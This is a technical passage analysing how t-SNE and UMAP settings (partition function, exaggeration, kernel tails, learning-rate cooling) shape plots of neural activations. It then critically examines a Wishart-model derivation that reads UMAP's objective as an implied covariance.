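Negative sampling uses the simpler probability w/(w + 1), which has no Z to adjust. Damrich and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to fixing Z at a constant, Z̄ = N/m. The best fit then has w = Z̄p, so the target similarity of two neighbours is proportional to Z̄. Drawing few random pairs (a small m) saves time but makes Z̄ very large.

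Damrich and colleagues checked this on three points that are all neighbours of one another. The graph has six directed edges, so p = 1/6 and the target similarity is Z̄/6. At Z̄ = 0.6 the target is 0.1, which puts the points 3 units apart, and at Z̄ = 3 it is 0.5, which puts them 1 unit apart. Beyond Z̄ = 6 the target exceeds 1, the Cauchy kernel's maximum, and all three points coincide. In real data, most pairs have p = 0, but a Cauchy similarity is always positive, so no layout matches the p's exactly. Damrich and colleagues still found that the sum of similarities in their plots rose steadily with Z̄.

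They then treated Z̄ as a dial. They plotted MNIST many times from the same graph, with 15 neighbours per point, and the same starting layout, changing only Z̄:

| Z̄ | Resulting plot of MNIST |
|---|---|
| far below 8 million | large; clusters spread out, lose their separation and overlap |
| 8.1 million, the partition function of a t-SNE run | close to t-SNE |
| 34 million, the value that noise-contrastive estimation learned | close to the plot from noise-contrastive estimation |
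| 980 million, which is N/m | close to UMAP: compact clusters with wide gaps |
| far above that | small; clusters begin to merge |

All of these runs kept Z̄ at N/m for the first 250 passes, which gathers the clusters before the repulsion grows. When Damrich and colleagues skipped this stage, clusters broke into fragments at low values of Z̄. A digit may therefore appear as two islands only because of how the run began.

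### How tight the clusters become: an example

Suppose there are 25,000 inputs, k = 15 neighbours, m = 5, and a graph with 250,000 edges, or 500,000 counted in both directions. Then p is 1/500,000. Böhm and colleagues found that t-SNE's partition function ended between 50n and 120n on nine datasets. The table uses 50n to 100n.

| | t-SNE | negative sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Z or Z̄ | 1.25 to 2.5 million | 125 million |
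| target similarity of neighbours (Z or Z̄, times p) | 2.5 to 5 | 250 |
| largest share of the pull between neighbours that their mutual push can cancel | 20% to 40% | 0.4% |

The Cauchy kernel cannot exceed 1, so neither target can be reached, and neighbours attract each other at any distance. Only repulsion from all the other points keeps a cluster from collapsing. Negative sampling makes this repulsion 50 to 100 times weaker relative to the attraction, so a cluster has to become much denser before the two balance.

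UMAP itself differs from this scheme in its kernel, which is 1/δ² instead of the Cauchy similarity. Its similarity 1/(1 + δ²) equals (1/δ²)/(1/δ² + 1), which has the form w/(w + 1) with w = 1/δ². This kernel has no upper limit, and it reaches 250 when neighbours are 0.063 apart. The points on a page can't all sit that close to their 20 or so neighbours and far from all other points, so real plots are looser. Damrich and colleagues found that the two kernels gave very similar pictures on MNIST.

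The difference between t-SNE and UMAP also depends on the number of inputs, n. UMAP's constant grows with the square of n, while t-SNE's partition function grew roughly in proportion to n in the datasets Böhm and colleagues tried. The ratio of the two is about 120 for the 70,000 MNIST images. It would be only two or three for the 800 sentences Liu and Wu plotted, if the same pattern holds for such a small dataset. UMAP's extra tightness should therefore matter most in plots of many thousands of activations. Small and large UMAP plots differ in their balance of attraction and repulsion, which complicates comparisons between them.

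### From t-SNE to Laplacian eigenmaps

Böhm and colleagues kept applying t-SNE's early exaggeration, which multiplies the attraction by a factor ρ, until the end of the run. On MNIST, ordinary t-SNE (ρ = 1) separated the ten digits with little white space between them. At ρ = 4 the clusters shrank, the white space grew, and two groups of similar digits appeared, 4/7/9 and 3/5/8, so that the plot closely resembled UMAP's. At ρ = 30 the clusters joined up, as they do in ForceAtlas2, a program for drawing networks. At values below 1 the clusters swelled and ran into one another.

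The match with UMAP held beyond MNIST. On most of the nine datasets, the distances in a UMAP plot correlated most strongly with those in a t-SNE plot at some ρ between 4 and 15, and the highest correlation was always above 0.94.

At very high ρ, the plot approaches Laplacian eigenmaps, an older method that uses eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian L as coordinates. When neighbours are close together, log(1 + δ²) is nearly δ², so the attraction is approximately a weighted sum of squared distances along the edges, which equals 2 tr(XᵀLX). *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) derives the same form for UMAP's attraction and describes UMAP as spectral clustering plus a repulsive term. This description fits best where neighbours are close together in the plot.

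Moving along this range can reverse a reader's conclusion. Böhm and colleagues placed 20 Gaussian clouds of 1,000 points each along a line in 50 dimensions, six standard deviations apart. Starting from random positions, ordinary t-SNE showed 20 separate islands and lost their order completely. At ρ = 30, the plot showed a curve that ran through the clouds in nearly the right order, but the clouds themselves were almost invisible. The data contain both the clouds and the line. If a layer encoded a quantity such as sentence length in this way, ordinary t-SNE would suggest discrete categories, while ρ = 30 would suggest a smooth scale.

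Extra attraction also reduces local detail. In MNIST, 34% of the images' 15 nearest neighbours in the data were among their 15 nearest in the plot at ρ = 1, 12% at ρ = 4 and 6% at ρ = 30.

### Heavier tails split the islands

Kobak, Linderman and colleagues (2019), in *Heavy-tailed kernels reveal a finer cluster structure in t-SNE visualisations*, varied the kernel itself. They used

w = (1 + δ²/α)^(−α),

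which is the Cauchy kernel at α = 1 and approaches a Gaussian as α grows. Smaller values of α give heavier tails.

To see what the tails do, take two clusters in which all distances within a cluster are equal and all distances between clusters are equal. Let c be the affinity of points in different clusters divided by the affinity of points in the same cluster. An exact match requires the similarities on the page to have the same ratio, which gives

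√[(α + δ_between²)/(α + δ_within²)] = c^(−1/(2α)).

With c = 0.01, the right-hand side is 10 at α = 1 and 100 at α = 0.5. The clusters have to move much farther apart even though the affinities have not changed. The formula assumes that the page has enough dimensions for an exact match, but Kobak and colleagues found the same trend in two dimensions with a pair of simulated clusters.

On MNIST, a nearly Gaussian kernel (α = 100) merged many digits, the Cauchy kernel separated them, and a heavier-tailed kernel (α = 0.5) broke each digit into several islands. Kobak and colleagues averaged the images in each island and found that the 4s had split into slanted, wide and looped versions, the 2s into those with a loop at the bottom left and those with a sharp angle, and the 1s by the slant of the stroke. Other random starts gave consistent results. *FUnc-SNE* (2025) found similar splits with a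 different program and traced them to dips in the density of images along certain directions in the original space. The heavier tails therefore enlarged a real feature of the data, although a dip in density is much less than the empty gap seen in the plot.

Other data gave similar results. For 23,822 cells from mouse cortex, setting α = 0.6 broke large islands into smaller ones that often matched the 133 cell types biologists had identified. The ordinary plot of 408,291 Russian-language books mainly separated those printed before the 1917 spelling reform from later ones. At α = 0.5, books on mathematics also formed their own island.

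Kobak and colleagues warn that t-SNE can show clusters in pure noise, and that heavier tails make this worse. Heavier tails can also make two groups look perfectly separate when intermediate points connect them. Even at a fixed α, the number of islands also depends on how long the program runs and what else is in the plot. MNIST broke into more pieces at α = 0.5 when Kobak and colleagues ran ten times as many iterations. The 4s also broke into more pieces when plotted without the other digits, but adding several unrelated random clusters to the dataset roughly restored their earlier shape.

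### The shape of UMAP's attraction

Changing the kernel alters both the pull and the push. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (Islam and Fleischer, 2025) separates the two. It writes each pull as a coefficient f, which depends on δ, times the vector between the two points. Both points move, so one pull at learning rate λ multiplies the distance between them by |1 + 2λf|. Since f is negative, the points get closer only if λf is greater than −1.

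At UMAP's default settings, f goes to minus infinity as δ goes to zero. At a learning rate of λ = 1, it passes −1 at a distance of 1.07. Two neighbours that are 0.5 apart have f ≈ −2.2, so a single pull carries them past each other and leaves them about 1.7 apart. At λ = 0.1, the same pull brings them to about 0.28. UMAP cools the learning rate to zero during the run, which lets its clusters tighten. On MNIST, the average distance between neighbours was 0.56 with cooling and 1.71 without it, and the clusters looked fuzzy without cooling. Damrich and colleagues had attributed the fuzziness to UMAP's repulsion, which becomes infinite as two points meet. Islam and Fleischer consider the attraction equally responsible.

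They also tested whether new islands come from the kernel's effect on the attraction or on the repulsion. UMAP's similarity is 1/(1 + aδ²ᵇ), and lowering b makes its tails heavier. When they set b = 0.4 in the repulsion alone, MNIST kept the same clusters, but they became more compact. When they set b = 0.4 in the attraction alone, new structure appeared inside the clusters and some of them split. For instance, closed-top 4s lay between the open-top 4s and the 9s.

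The formula for f suggests a reason. With the default a ≈ 1.58, lowering b from 0.89 to 0.4 makes the pull about 3.5 times stronger at a distance of 0.1 and about 2.5 times weaker at a distance of 5. Points in a tight subgroup therefore pull on each other more strongly and on the rest of the cluster more weakly. Islam and Fleischer allow that some of the new islands may be over-fragmentation rather than meaningful structure.

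### When the exact kernel matters

Böhm and colleagues report that replacing UMAP's default kernel with the plain Cauchy kernel hardly changes the picture, while Kobak and colleagues report striking changes from heavier tails. They tested changes of very different size. One way to compare kernels is to work out how far apart two points must be for their similarity to fall to 0.01:

| Kernel | Distance at similarity 0.01 | Plot of MNIST |
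|---|---|---|
| t-SNE with α = 100 | 2.2 | many digits run together |
| Cauchy | 9.9 | digits form clusters |
| UMAP default (a ≈ 1.58, b ≈ 0.89) | 10.2 | nearly the same as with the Cauchy kernel |
| UMAP with min-dist near zero (a ≈ 1.93, b ≈ 0.79) | 12 | no splits within digits |
| t-SNE with α = 0.5 | 71 | digits split |
| UMAP with a = 1, b = 0.3 | about 2,100 | digits split |

The kernels that researchers found interchangeable have almost the same tails. Lowering UMAP's min-dist from the default of 0.1 to zero also barely changes the tails, moving the distance only from 10 to 12. This explains why McInnes and colleagues could regard min-dist as aesthetic, and why Kobak and colleagues had to set b by hand to see splits within the digits.

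Switching between t-SNE and UMAP at default settings therefore greatly changes the balance between attraction and repulsion but barely changes the output kernel's tails.

### Which features move

| Visible feature | With more attraction | With heavier tails |
|---|---|---|
| width of the islands | shrinks | shrinks relative to the gaps |
| gaps between islands | widen, then close as islands merge | widen |
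| number of islands | falls at the high end | rises |
| links between groups | become visible | disappear |
| broad grouping of the points | stays until islands merge | stays, with splits inside the groups |

A plot can preserve the broad grouping even when it preserves few exact neighbours. MNIST has about 7,000 images of each digit, so an image can lose nearly all of its 15 nearest neighbours and still sit among images of the same digit. Heavier tails also preserve the grouping. Kobak and colleagues found that the small islands at α = 0.5 usually came from adjacent parts of the ordinary t-SNE plot.

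The evidence is mixed on how attraction affects the arrangement of the islands. *Quantifying Local and Global Fidelity of Nonlinear Embeddings* (2026) raised the exaggeration from 1 to 32. The local fidelity score fell from 0.370 to 0.045, while the global score stayed within 0.011, so the clusters tightened but their arrangement hardly changed. Damrich and colleagues used a different score and found that distances in the plot usually tracked the original distances better as attraction increased.

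The starting layout has a clearer effect on the arrangement. Islam and Fleischer ran UMAP on MNIST 100 times from random positions and compared the plots after rotating and scaling them to align. The average mismatch was 0.78, compared with 0.13 when the runs started from principal components. The clusters kept their shapes but landed in different places. UMAP pulls neighbours together only very weakly at long range, so those that start far apart may never come together. Adding a pull that grows with distance reduced the mismatch to 0.49.

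## Deriving a kernel covariance from the objective

Ravuri and Lawrence interpret the Cauchy kernel and the repulsion weight as parts of a probability model in which every layout X implies a covariance between the data points. Their argument extends an older result about PCA and Laplacian eigenmaps, where the algebra is exact.

### PCA as inference in a Wishart model

We assume that each unit's activations on the n inputs are one draw from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix M, and that the units are independent. Multiplying a unit's activations in pairs gives an n × n matrix, and YYᵀ is the sum of these matrices over all d units. By definition, this sum has a Wishart distribution with scale matrix M and d degrees of freedom. Its mean is dM, so S = YYᵀ/d estimates M.

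Seen as a function of M, the log-density is

−(d/2) [ log|M| + tr(M⁻¹S) ] + constant,

where |M| is the determinant and tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The determinant term favours small variances. The trace term penalises variances that are too small for the data.

*Dimensionality Reduction as Probabilistic Inference* (Ravuri, Vargas and colleagues, 2023) proves that the Gaussian density of Y has the same form. This holds even when there are fewer units than inputs and YYᵀ has no inverse, as in the BERT layers with 768 units and 800 sentences. We therefore need only the table YYᵀ to compare layouts. In the earlier three-input example, the 20-to-1 preference between two layouts depended on the twelve activations only through their 3 × 3 table.

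A kernel enters when M depends on the layout. For PCA the choice is

M = XXᵀ + σ²I.

The entry of XXᵀ for two inputs is the dot product of their positions, which is the linear kernel. I is the identity matrix, so σ² adds to every variance but to no covariance, and acts as independent noise on each data point. In Theorem 2 of Ravuri and colleagues, X has a flat prior, and the layout with the highest posterior consists of the eigenvectors of S with the largest eigenvalues λ, each scaled by √(λ − σ²). This layout is the PCA plot, up to rotation and the scaling of the axes.

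In the three-input example, S has eigenvalues of 3.43, 1 and 0.07. If each input gets a single coordinate, the best σ² is the average of the two smaller eigenvalues, 0.54, and the positions are 0.89, 1.45 and 0. The implied covariance of inputs 1 and 2 is 0.89 × 1.45 = 1.29, compared with 1.5 in the data. Input 3 is at zero, so its implied covariance with the other two is zero, as in the data.

Several other methods fit the same scheme, since each computes an n × n matrix from Y and plots its leading eigenvectors. Isomap, for instance, starts from shortest-path lengths through the neighbour graph instead of straight-line distances. Ravuri and colleagues replace S with the method's own matrix, and the theorem still applies. However, the original justification for the model does not carry over to Isomap, because independent Gaussian units guarantee a Wishart distribution for YYᵀ but not for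 a matrix of shortest paths.

A GPLVM keeps YYᵀ but replaces the linear kernel XXᵀ with a nonlinear one, such as the Cauchy kernel. Eigenvectors then no longer give the best layout, so it has to be found by numerical optimization. The Wishart distribution still follows from the Gaussian assumption about the units.

### Laplacian eigenmaps and the inverse covariance

The model uses the graph Laplacian L as an estimate of the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix. In a Gaussian model, a zero in the precision matrix means that two data points are independent given all the others. L has zeros for pairs that are not neighbours and negative entries for neighbours, which correspond to a positive association. If L is the precision matrix, each data point depends directly on its neighbours, and on distant points only through chains of neighbours.

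The Wishart model for Laplacian eigenmaps, which Ravuri and Lawrence (2025), in *Transformers as Unrolled Inference in Probabilistic Laplacian Eigenmaps*, restate, is

d·L | X ~ Wishart((XXᵀ + βI)⁻¹, d).

The linear kernel is the same as in PCA, with β as the noise, but the whole covariance matrix is now inverted. The best layout uses the eigenvectors of L with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues. For the chain 1–2–3 from the first section, the eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3, and the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 is proportional to (1, 0, −1), so the model places the three points along a line in chain order.

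Replacing L with the true inverse of S would return the PCA directions, since a matrix and its inverse share their eigenvectors. The noise estimate would still differ, because it would be the harmonic mean of the leftover eigenvalues (0.14 in the three-input example) instead of their ordinary mean (0.54).

However, L is not the inverse of S, so the Gaussian justification for the model does not hold for L. L contains whole numbers and each of its rows sums to zero, which a draw from this Wishart distribution would essentially never produce. Even the exact inverse of a Wishart matrix follows a different distribution, the inverse Wishart. The theorem therefore shows that Laplacian eigenmaps and MAP inference in this model give the same layout, but not that neighbour graphs of Gaussian activations follow the model. The probability calculation also doesn't include the step from Y to L.

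### Random graphs without a kernel covariance

The 2023 paper also covers t-SNE and UMAP, but in a different way. It treats the neighbour graph as random and gives it two distributions, one calculated from the activations and one from the layout. For UMAP, each pair of points independently has an edge with probability w, the pair's similarity in the layout. For t-SNE, a single draw picks one pair, with probability w/Z. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is exactly the published loss for each method.

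A complete model also needs a rule for how the activations depend on the graph. In this framework, that rule adds a term to the objective that does not involve X, so changing the rule does not move the points in the plot. Ravuri and colleagues suggest a Gaussian whose inverse covariance is L plus a small multiple of the identity. They placed points at random on a line, drew edges with UMAP's probabilities, and sampled a unit's activations from a closely related Gaussian model on that graph. The samples looked much like those from an ordinary Gaussian process on the line. In another test, a graph model of this kind was fitted to about 1,000 mouse brain cells. It predicted the activity of 3,000 genes in 1,000 held-out cells with less error than a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network.

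These results show that the graph contains usable information about the data, but they do not link the plotted positions to any particular covariance. Adding one data point also changes the covariance between all the others, which cannot happen in a Gaussian process indexed by the positions. In their later paper, Ravuri and Lawrence put the layout's own kernel into the covariance. The steps below come from the fifth version of that paper (May 2025).

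### From the contrastive objective to random edges

Their starting point is the effective loss of UMAP's program, in the contrastive form that Damrich and colleagues gave it. With a binary neighbour graph and the Cauchy kernel, the program maximises approximately

Σ Aᵢⱼ log wᵢⱼ + ε̃ Σ (1 − Aᵢⱼ) log(1 − wᵢⱼ),

with both sums over all pairs.

**The repulsion weight (approximation).** For every edge, the program draws m random pairs to push apart, so ε̃ is m times the number of edges, divided by the number of pairs without an edge. If each point has k neighbours, there are nk links from a point to a neighbour, but some of them run in both directions between the same two points. Ravuri and Lawrence estimate that nk/1.5 distinct edges remain. The number of non-neighbouring pairs is close to n²/2, which gives

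ε̃ ≈ 4mk/3n.

With 25,000 inputs, 15 neighbours and 5 random pairs per edge, there are about 250,000 edges among 312 million pairs, and ε̃ is 0.004. Approximating the denominator changes ε̃ by less than 0.1%. The factor of 1.5 is a rule of thumb and will vary with the data.

**Edges with probability ε̃w (bound).** For any ε̃ between 0 and 1, Bernoulli's inequality gives

ε̃ log(1 − w) ≤ log(1 − ε̃w).

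Replace the left-hand side with the right-hand side in the objective and add log ε̃ for every edge, which is a constant. The result is

Σ [ Aᵢⱼ log(ε̃wᵢⱼ) + (1 − Aᵢⱼ) log(1 − ε̃wᵢⱼ) ].

This is the log-likelihood of a random graph in which each pair of points has an edge with probability ε̃w = ε̃/(1 + distance²), independently of the other pairs. (It counts each pair twice, which doubles the total but does not affect the best layout.) In the example, two points in the same place have only a 0.4% chance of an edge, but a point that coincides with 5,000 others would still have 20 neighbours on average, which is about the average for the whole graph.

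UMAP's objective is therefore a lower bound on this log-likelihood, up to the constant. The two nearly agree for points far apart. For two non-neighbours one unit apart, UMAP's term is −0.0028 and the likelihood's is −0.0020. As two non-neighbours get closer together, UMAP's penalty grows without limit, while the likelihood's never exceeds about 0.004. The layout that maximises UMAP's objective may not maximise the likelihood.

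**Small ε̃ and large n (approximations).** When ε̃ is small, log(1 − ε̃w) is close to −ε̃w. At ε̃ = 0.004 the error is at most about 0.2%. When n is large, nearly all pairs are non-neighbours, so the repulsion can run over all pairs, including the edges. This adds at most 0.004 per edge in the example. What remains is

Σ Aᵢⱼ log wᵢⱼ − ε̃ Σ wᵢⱼ.

The attraction contains the logarithm of the Cauchy kernel, and the repulsion contains the kernel itself.

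### From random edges to a Wishart model

Let P be the n × n matrix of the similarities w, with ones on its diagonal, and let log P be its entrywise logarithm.

**From A to L (equality).** The diagonal of log P is zero, because log 1 = 0. Only the off-diagonal entries of L matter when we multiply L and log P entry by entry and add the results, and those entries are the entries of −A. Therefore

Σ Aᵢⱼ log wᵢⱼ = −tr(L log P).

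For the chain 1–2–3 with points at 0, 1 and 3, the edge similarities are 0.5 and 0.2, and both sides of the equation equal −4.61.

log P cannot be a covariance matrix, because it would give each data point zero variance but non-zero covariances. Double centring fixes this by subtracting the mean of each row and then the mean of each column. The result is H log P H, where H is the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries are all 1/n. This is a valid covariance matrix for any layout, and for the three points its variances are 0.97, 0.51 and 1.58. Every row and column of L sums to zero, so the terms removed by centring contribute nothing to the attraction, and this step is an equality.

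Centring also turns the repulsion into a trace. The sum of all the w's equals n² − n·tr(HPH), so the objective becomes

−tr(L · H log P H) + nε̃ tr(HPH) + constant.

Compare this with the log-density of a Wishart distribution for L that has n degrees of freedom and an inverse scale matrix M:

½ [ −tr(LM) + n log|M| ] + constant.

(The constant contains log|L|, which is undefined when L has no inverse but does not depend on X.) Both expressions have a term in which L multiplies a matrix and a term without L. But the same matrix M must appear in both terms of the Wishart density, while UMAP's objective has log P in one and P in the other.

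**The replacement for log P (approximation).** The final model amounts to using

log w ≈ ½(w − 1/w).

The replacement is very accurate when w is near 1, meaning the two points are close together. At a distance of 0.5, the exact value is −0.223 and the replacement gives −0.225. At a distance of 1 they are −0.69 and −0.75, and at a distance of 10 they are −4.6 and −50. The replacement always overstates the attraction, so it is also a bound.

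The linear kernel comes from the 1/w in this formula. For the Cauchy kernel, 1/w is 1 + distance². Double centring removes the 1 and turns −½ × distance² into the product of the two positions, measured from the centre of the plot. This is the identity behind classical multidimensional scaling, and it is exact. So

H log P H ≈ ½HPH + XXᵀ.

**The determinant (approximation).** The repulsion must now take the form n log|M|. Adding ½ε̃⁻¹I to M makes this possible. The log determinant of ½ε̃⁻¹I + ½HPH is a constant plus log|I + ε̃HPH|, which is approximately ε̃ tr(HPH) when ε̃HPH is small. Multiplying ε̃ tr(HPH) by n gives the repulsion in the objective. The added ½ε̃⁻¹I also contributes a multiple of tr(L) to the other term of the density, but this does not depend on the layout.

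"Small" here means that the eigenvalues of ε̃HPH are well below 1. A tight cluster of many points gives HPH a large eigenvalue, so a small ε̃ does not guarantee this. Because M is a single matrix, the determinant also has to include XXᵀ, which adds an outward push on the layout that UMAP's objective doesn't have.

The final model is

L | X ~ Wishart with inverse scale matrix M = 0.5ε̃⁻¹I + 0.5HPH + XXᵀ.

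M is the implied covariance. To apply it to the activations, we have to treat L as their precision matrix. For the linear kernel, Ravuri and colleagues start with a Gaussian model for each unit in which a Wishart matrix links the layout to the data. They prove that this model becomes an ordinary Gaussian with covariance XXᵀ + σ²I as the degrees of freedom grow. Reading M the same way gives each unit a Gaussian distribution over the inputs, whose variance comes from noise, the Cauchy kernel and the linear kernel.

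In a footnote to the paper on transformers, Ravuri and Lawrence simplify the objective to minimising tr(LXXᵀ) + Σ 1/(1 + distance²). This shorthand leaves out the weights but shows that the linear kernel holds neighbours together while the Cauchy kernel keeps points apart. Draganov and Dohn had already proposed a related objective. They put nonlinear kernels on both the data and the plot in locally linear embedding, a classical method that reconstructs each point from its neighbours, and consistently obtained UMAP's plots with standard gradient descent.

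### How large the three terms are

For 25,000 inputs with 15 neighbours and 5 random pairs per edge, the noise variance is 0.5/0.004 = 125. The Cauchy kernel adds 0.5 to the variance of each point, or slightly less after centring. The linear kernel adds the squared distance from the centre of the plot, which is 100 for a point 10 units out. The implied variance of that point is therefore about 225, and the Cauchy kernel contributes 0.2% of it.

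The noise belongs to each point separately, so covariances between points come from the two kernels alone:

| Positions of two inputs | Cauchy part | Linear part | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| same spot, at the centre | 0.5 | 0 | 0.004 |
| same spot, 10 units from the centre | 0.5 | 100 | 0.45 |
| both 10 units out, at right angles | 0.0025 | 0 | almost 0 |
| both 10 units out, on opposite sides | 0.001 | −100 | −0.44 |

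The implied kernel therefore differs from the Cauchy kernel. Under a pure Cauchy kernel, two points in the same spot would have a correlation of 1 wherever that spot lay, and no two points could have a negative correlation. Under the full model, a tight cluster in the middle of the plot implies almost no correlation between its members, while an equally tight cluster near the edge implies a substantial one. Few people would guess this from a UMAP plot, and UMAP's own loss gives the centre of the plot no special role.

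The model's predictions for distances show the same imbalance. Per unit, the expected squared difference between two activation vectors is

250 + (1 − w) + distance²,

where the 250 is the noise of both points and the distance is the one in the plot. The Cauchy term can change this by at most 1. Ravuri and colleagues derive the exact distribution of such distances for independent Gaussian units. With 768 units, its standard deviation is about 5% of the mean, or 13 here. The Cauchy term would be undetectable in any single pair of inputs, and only the combined evidence of very many pairs could reveal it.

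We should not rely much on the linear term to describe the activations of widely separated islands. It comes from the replacement for log P, which is accurate for points up to about one unit apart. The replacement can work reasonably well for the optimisation because UMAP's attraction acts only along edges, most of which are short, but the implied covariance applies to every pair of points. For two points 20 units apart, the final model adds about 401 to the expected squared difference. If we keep H log P H as it was before the replacement, the model adds 2 log(401), or about 12. The large predicted difference between distant islands therefore comes almost entirely from the replacement.

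### Noise set by the program

The noise variance in the final model is 0.5/ε̃, or 3n/8mk, which depends only on the number of inputs and the program's settings, whereas in probabilistic PCA the data determine it. Under the same settings, it is 4 for 800 inputs, 125 for 25,000 and 350 for 70,000. Recording more inputs from an unchanged layer would therefore raise the noise variance, as would lowering the number of random pairs.

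The model cannot estimate the noise from the activations, because they enter it only through L. An impostor dataset with much weaker clusters therefore has the same implied covariance as the original, so the variances in M cannot be right for both datasets.

t-SNE has a different balance. Its repulsion is the logarithm of the partition function Z, and at any given layout the gradient of that logarithm equals the gradient of a repulsion with weight (edges counted in both directions)/Z. In the example with 25,000 inputs, this is 500,000 divided by 1.25 to 2.5 million, or 0.2 to 0.4. Putting this weight into the same formula gives a noise variance of 1.25 to 2.5. At the centre of the plot, the Cauchy kernel then supplies 17% to 29% of the variance, compared with 0.4% for UMAP. The price is that ε̃ is no longer small, and the determinant step relied on its being small. The derivation is therefore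 on firmer ground for UMAP, where the Cauchy kernel hardly contributes to the covariance, than for t-SNE, where it would contribute more.

Ravuri and Lawrence noticed the imbalance for UMAP. In the December 2024 version, they called the model misspecified because the kernel's variance is so low. A misspecified model could not plausibly have generated the data, even with its best parameters. The imbalance is visible in the formula in the May 2025 version, which contains both the term 0.5ε̃⁻¹I and a Cauchy kernel with a weight of 0.5.

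### A flat prior and an assumption in the likelihood

The prior in the MAP inference is flat, so it does not favour ten tight islands over one even cloud, and it does not explain the islands in a UMAP plot. When Ravuri and colleagues ran the 2023 models in Stan, a general-purpose program for statistical inference, they used a nearly flat prior, a very wide Cauchy distribution on each coordinate. They used 250 images, made from ten handwritten digits in 25 rotations each, and the results could be compared with those of the standard programs for the same methods.

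The assumption about the kernel is part of the likelihood, not the prior. More data usually reduce the influence of a prior, but they don't reduce the influence of the kernel, because the kernel defines what each position means. With a linear kernel alone, the best layout is the one Laplacian eigenmaps produces. Adding the Cauchy term changes the best layout, even though the graph contains no new information.

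## How well the derivation holds, and other readings of the same objective

Ravuri and Lawrence use several approximations to derive a Gaussian covariance from UMAP's objective, and they don't report how much each one changes the objective. We calculated the figures below ourselves from their formulas, using the same setting as before, with 25,000 inputs, 15 neighbours and 5 random pairs per edge, so that ε̃ = 0.004. Again, w is the Cauchy similarity of two plotted points, P is the matrix of all these similarities, and M = 0.5ε̃⁻¹I + 0.5HPH + XXᵀ is the implied covariance.

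### Long edges

UMAP's attraction between two neighbours is log w, which the derivation replaces with ½(w − 1/w). This expression equals sinh(log w), and sinh u differs from u only in terms of third order and higher. The replacement is therefore accurate for close pairs, where log w is near 0, but inaccurate for distant ones.

| Squared distance | log w | Replacement | Slope of log w | Slope of replacement |
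|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.69 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.63 |
| 9 | −2.30 | −4.95 | −0.1 | −0.51 |
| 99 | −4.61 | −50.0 | −0.01 | −0.50 |

The slopes show how fast the attraction term falls as the squared distance grows. In UMAP the slope approaches zero, so neighbours that are far apart barely attract each other. After the replacement, the slope is always −½ or steeper, so the edge acts like a spring that pulls harder the further it stretches.

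A layout involves a tradeoff between long and short edges, and the replacement penalizes long edges more heavily. In UMAP's objective, one edge with a squared distance of 99 carries the same penalty as 7 edges of length 1. After the replacement, it carries the same penalty as 67. In Laplacian eigenmaps, where the penalty is the squared distance, it carries the same penalty as 99. The replacement alone removes most of the difference between UMAP and Laplacian eigenmaps.

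*UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* treats the difference as minor. It writes the attraction as log(1 + a × distance²) and argues that, because this function is concave and always increases with distance, it has the same minimisation landscape as the squared distance. Both functions are lowest when neighbours coincide, but repulsion prevents that. Once some edges have to be long, penalties of 7 and 99 lead to different layouts.

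### Small entries and large eigenvalues

The repulsion step replaces a trace with a determinant, which is accurate if the eigenvalues of ε̃HPH are well below 1. Every entry of ε̃P is at most 0.004, but each row has 25,000 entries, so the eigenvalues aren't necessarily small. A larger dataset doesn't help, because the product ε̃n equals 4 × 5 × 15 / 3 = 100 at these settings for any number of inputs.

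Suppose the plot has ten tight islands of equal size, far apart. Then ε̃HPH has nine eigenvalues of 10. The approximation is accurate only if log(1 + 10) is close to 10, but it is 2.4. The next table compares the two forms of the repulsion for several layouts. Values are in units of n, and higher values mean a greater reward for spreading the points out.

| Layout | Trace (UMAP's form) | Determinant |
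|---|---|---|
| all points in one spot | 0 | 0 |
| two tight islands | 50 | 3.9 |
| ten tight islands | 90 | 21.6 |
| every point far from every other | 100 | 99.8 |

With the trace, ten tight islands achieve 90% of the maximum reward, so breaking them up can improve UMAP's objective only a little. With the determinant, they achieve 21.6%. The Wishart model therefore discourages tight islands much more than UMAP does. The final model also puts XXᵀ inside the determinant. If the ten islands lie on a circle of radius 10, this raises the 21.6% to about 35%, still far below 90%.

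The approximation still fails when islands have some width, as they do in real plots. Once a layout has settled, enlarging it very slightly must leave the loss unchanged. For UMAP's effective loss with the Cauchy kernel, this means that the sum of 1 − w over all edges equals ε̃ times the sum of w over all non-neighbours. Islam and Fleischer measured an average distance of 0.56 between neighbours in MNIST, and at that distance 1 − w is about 0.24. With 20 edges per point, ε̃ times the total similarity of an average point is then about 5, and the largest eigenvalue of ε̃P is at least that large. Centring removes only one direction, so a plot with several islands of similar size still has eigenvalues of this order. For an eigenvalue of 5, the logarithm of 1 + 5 is 1.8, which is far below 5.

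The errors in the attraction and the repulsion together change the gaps between islands. Take two tight islands of 12,500 points with 100 edges running between them. UMAP's objective is best when they are 79 units apart. The final Wishart model is best at 16. (An actual run of UMAP would probably stop long before 79, because the forces between distant points are so weak.)

### The Laplacian as a precision matrix

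A Wishart density requires a matrix with an inverse, and the graph Laplacian L has none. The missing inverse breaks the part of the density that doesn't depend on the layout, and it also affects the part that does.

L has one zero eigenvalue for every separate piece of the neighbour graph. If two islands have no edges between them, moving them apart leaves tr(LM) unchanged, because it depends only on distances along edges, while log|M| grows without limit. The likelihood therefore has no maximum, and with a flat prior the posterior has none either. UMAP's objective also improves as the islands separate, but it approaches a finite limit. Even when the graph is in one piece, the likelihood grows without limit as the whole plot moves away from the origin, so the model makes sense only for positions measured from the centre. A prior that favoured compact plots would fix both problems, but it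 would add an assumption that UMAP doesn't contain.

The usual fix is to add a small constant γ to the diagonal of L so that the matrix has an inverse. That inverse depends heavily on γ, and the graph doesn't determine which value is right. For the chain 1–2–3, γ = 1 gives the two end points a correlation of 0.20, and γ = 0.01 gives them 0.97.

Ravuri and Lawrence know that L is a matrix of whole numbers and the Wishart distribution is continuous. They compare their use of it to classification by linear regression, which fits a straight line to labels of 0 and 1. The comparison is a fair defence of the layouts, since such a line often sorts the cases correctly. But it is a poor defence of the covariance, because the fitted values can be below 0 or above 1, so nobody should read them as probabilities. The same caution applies to the entries of M.

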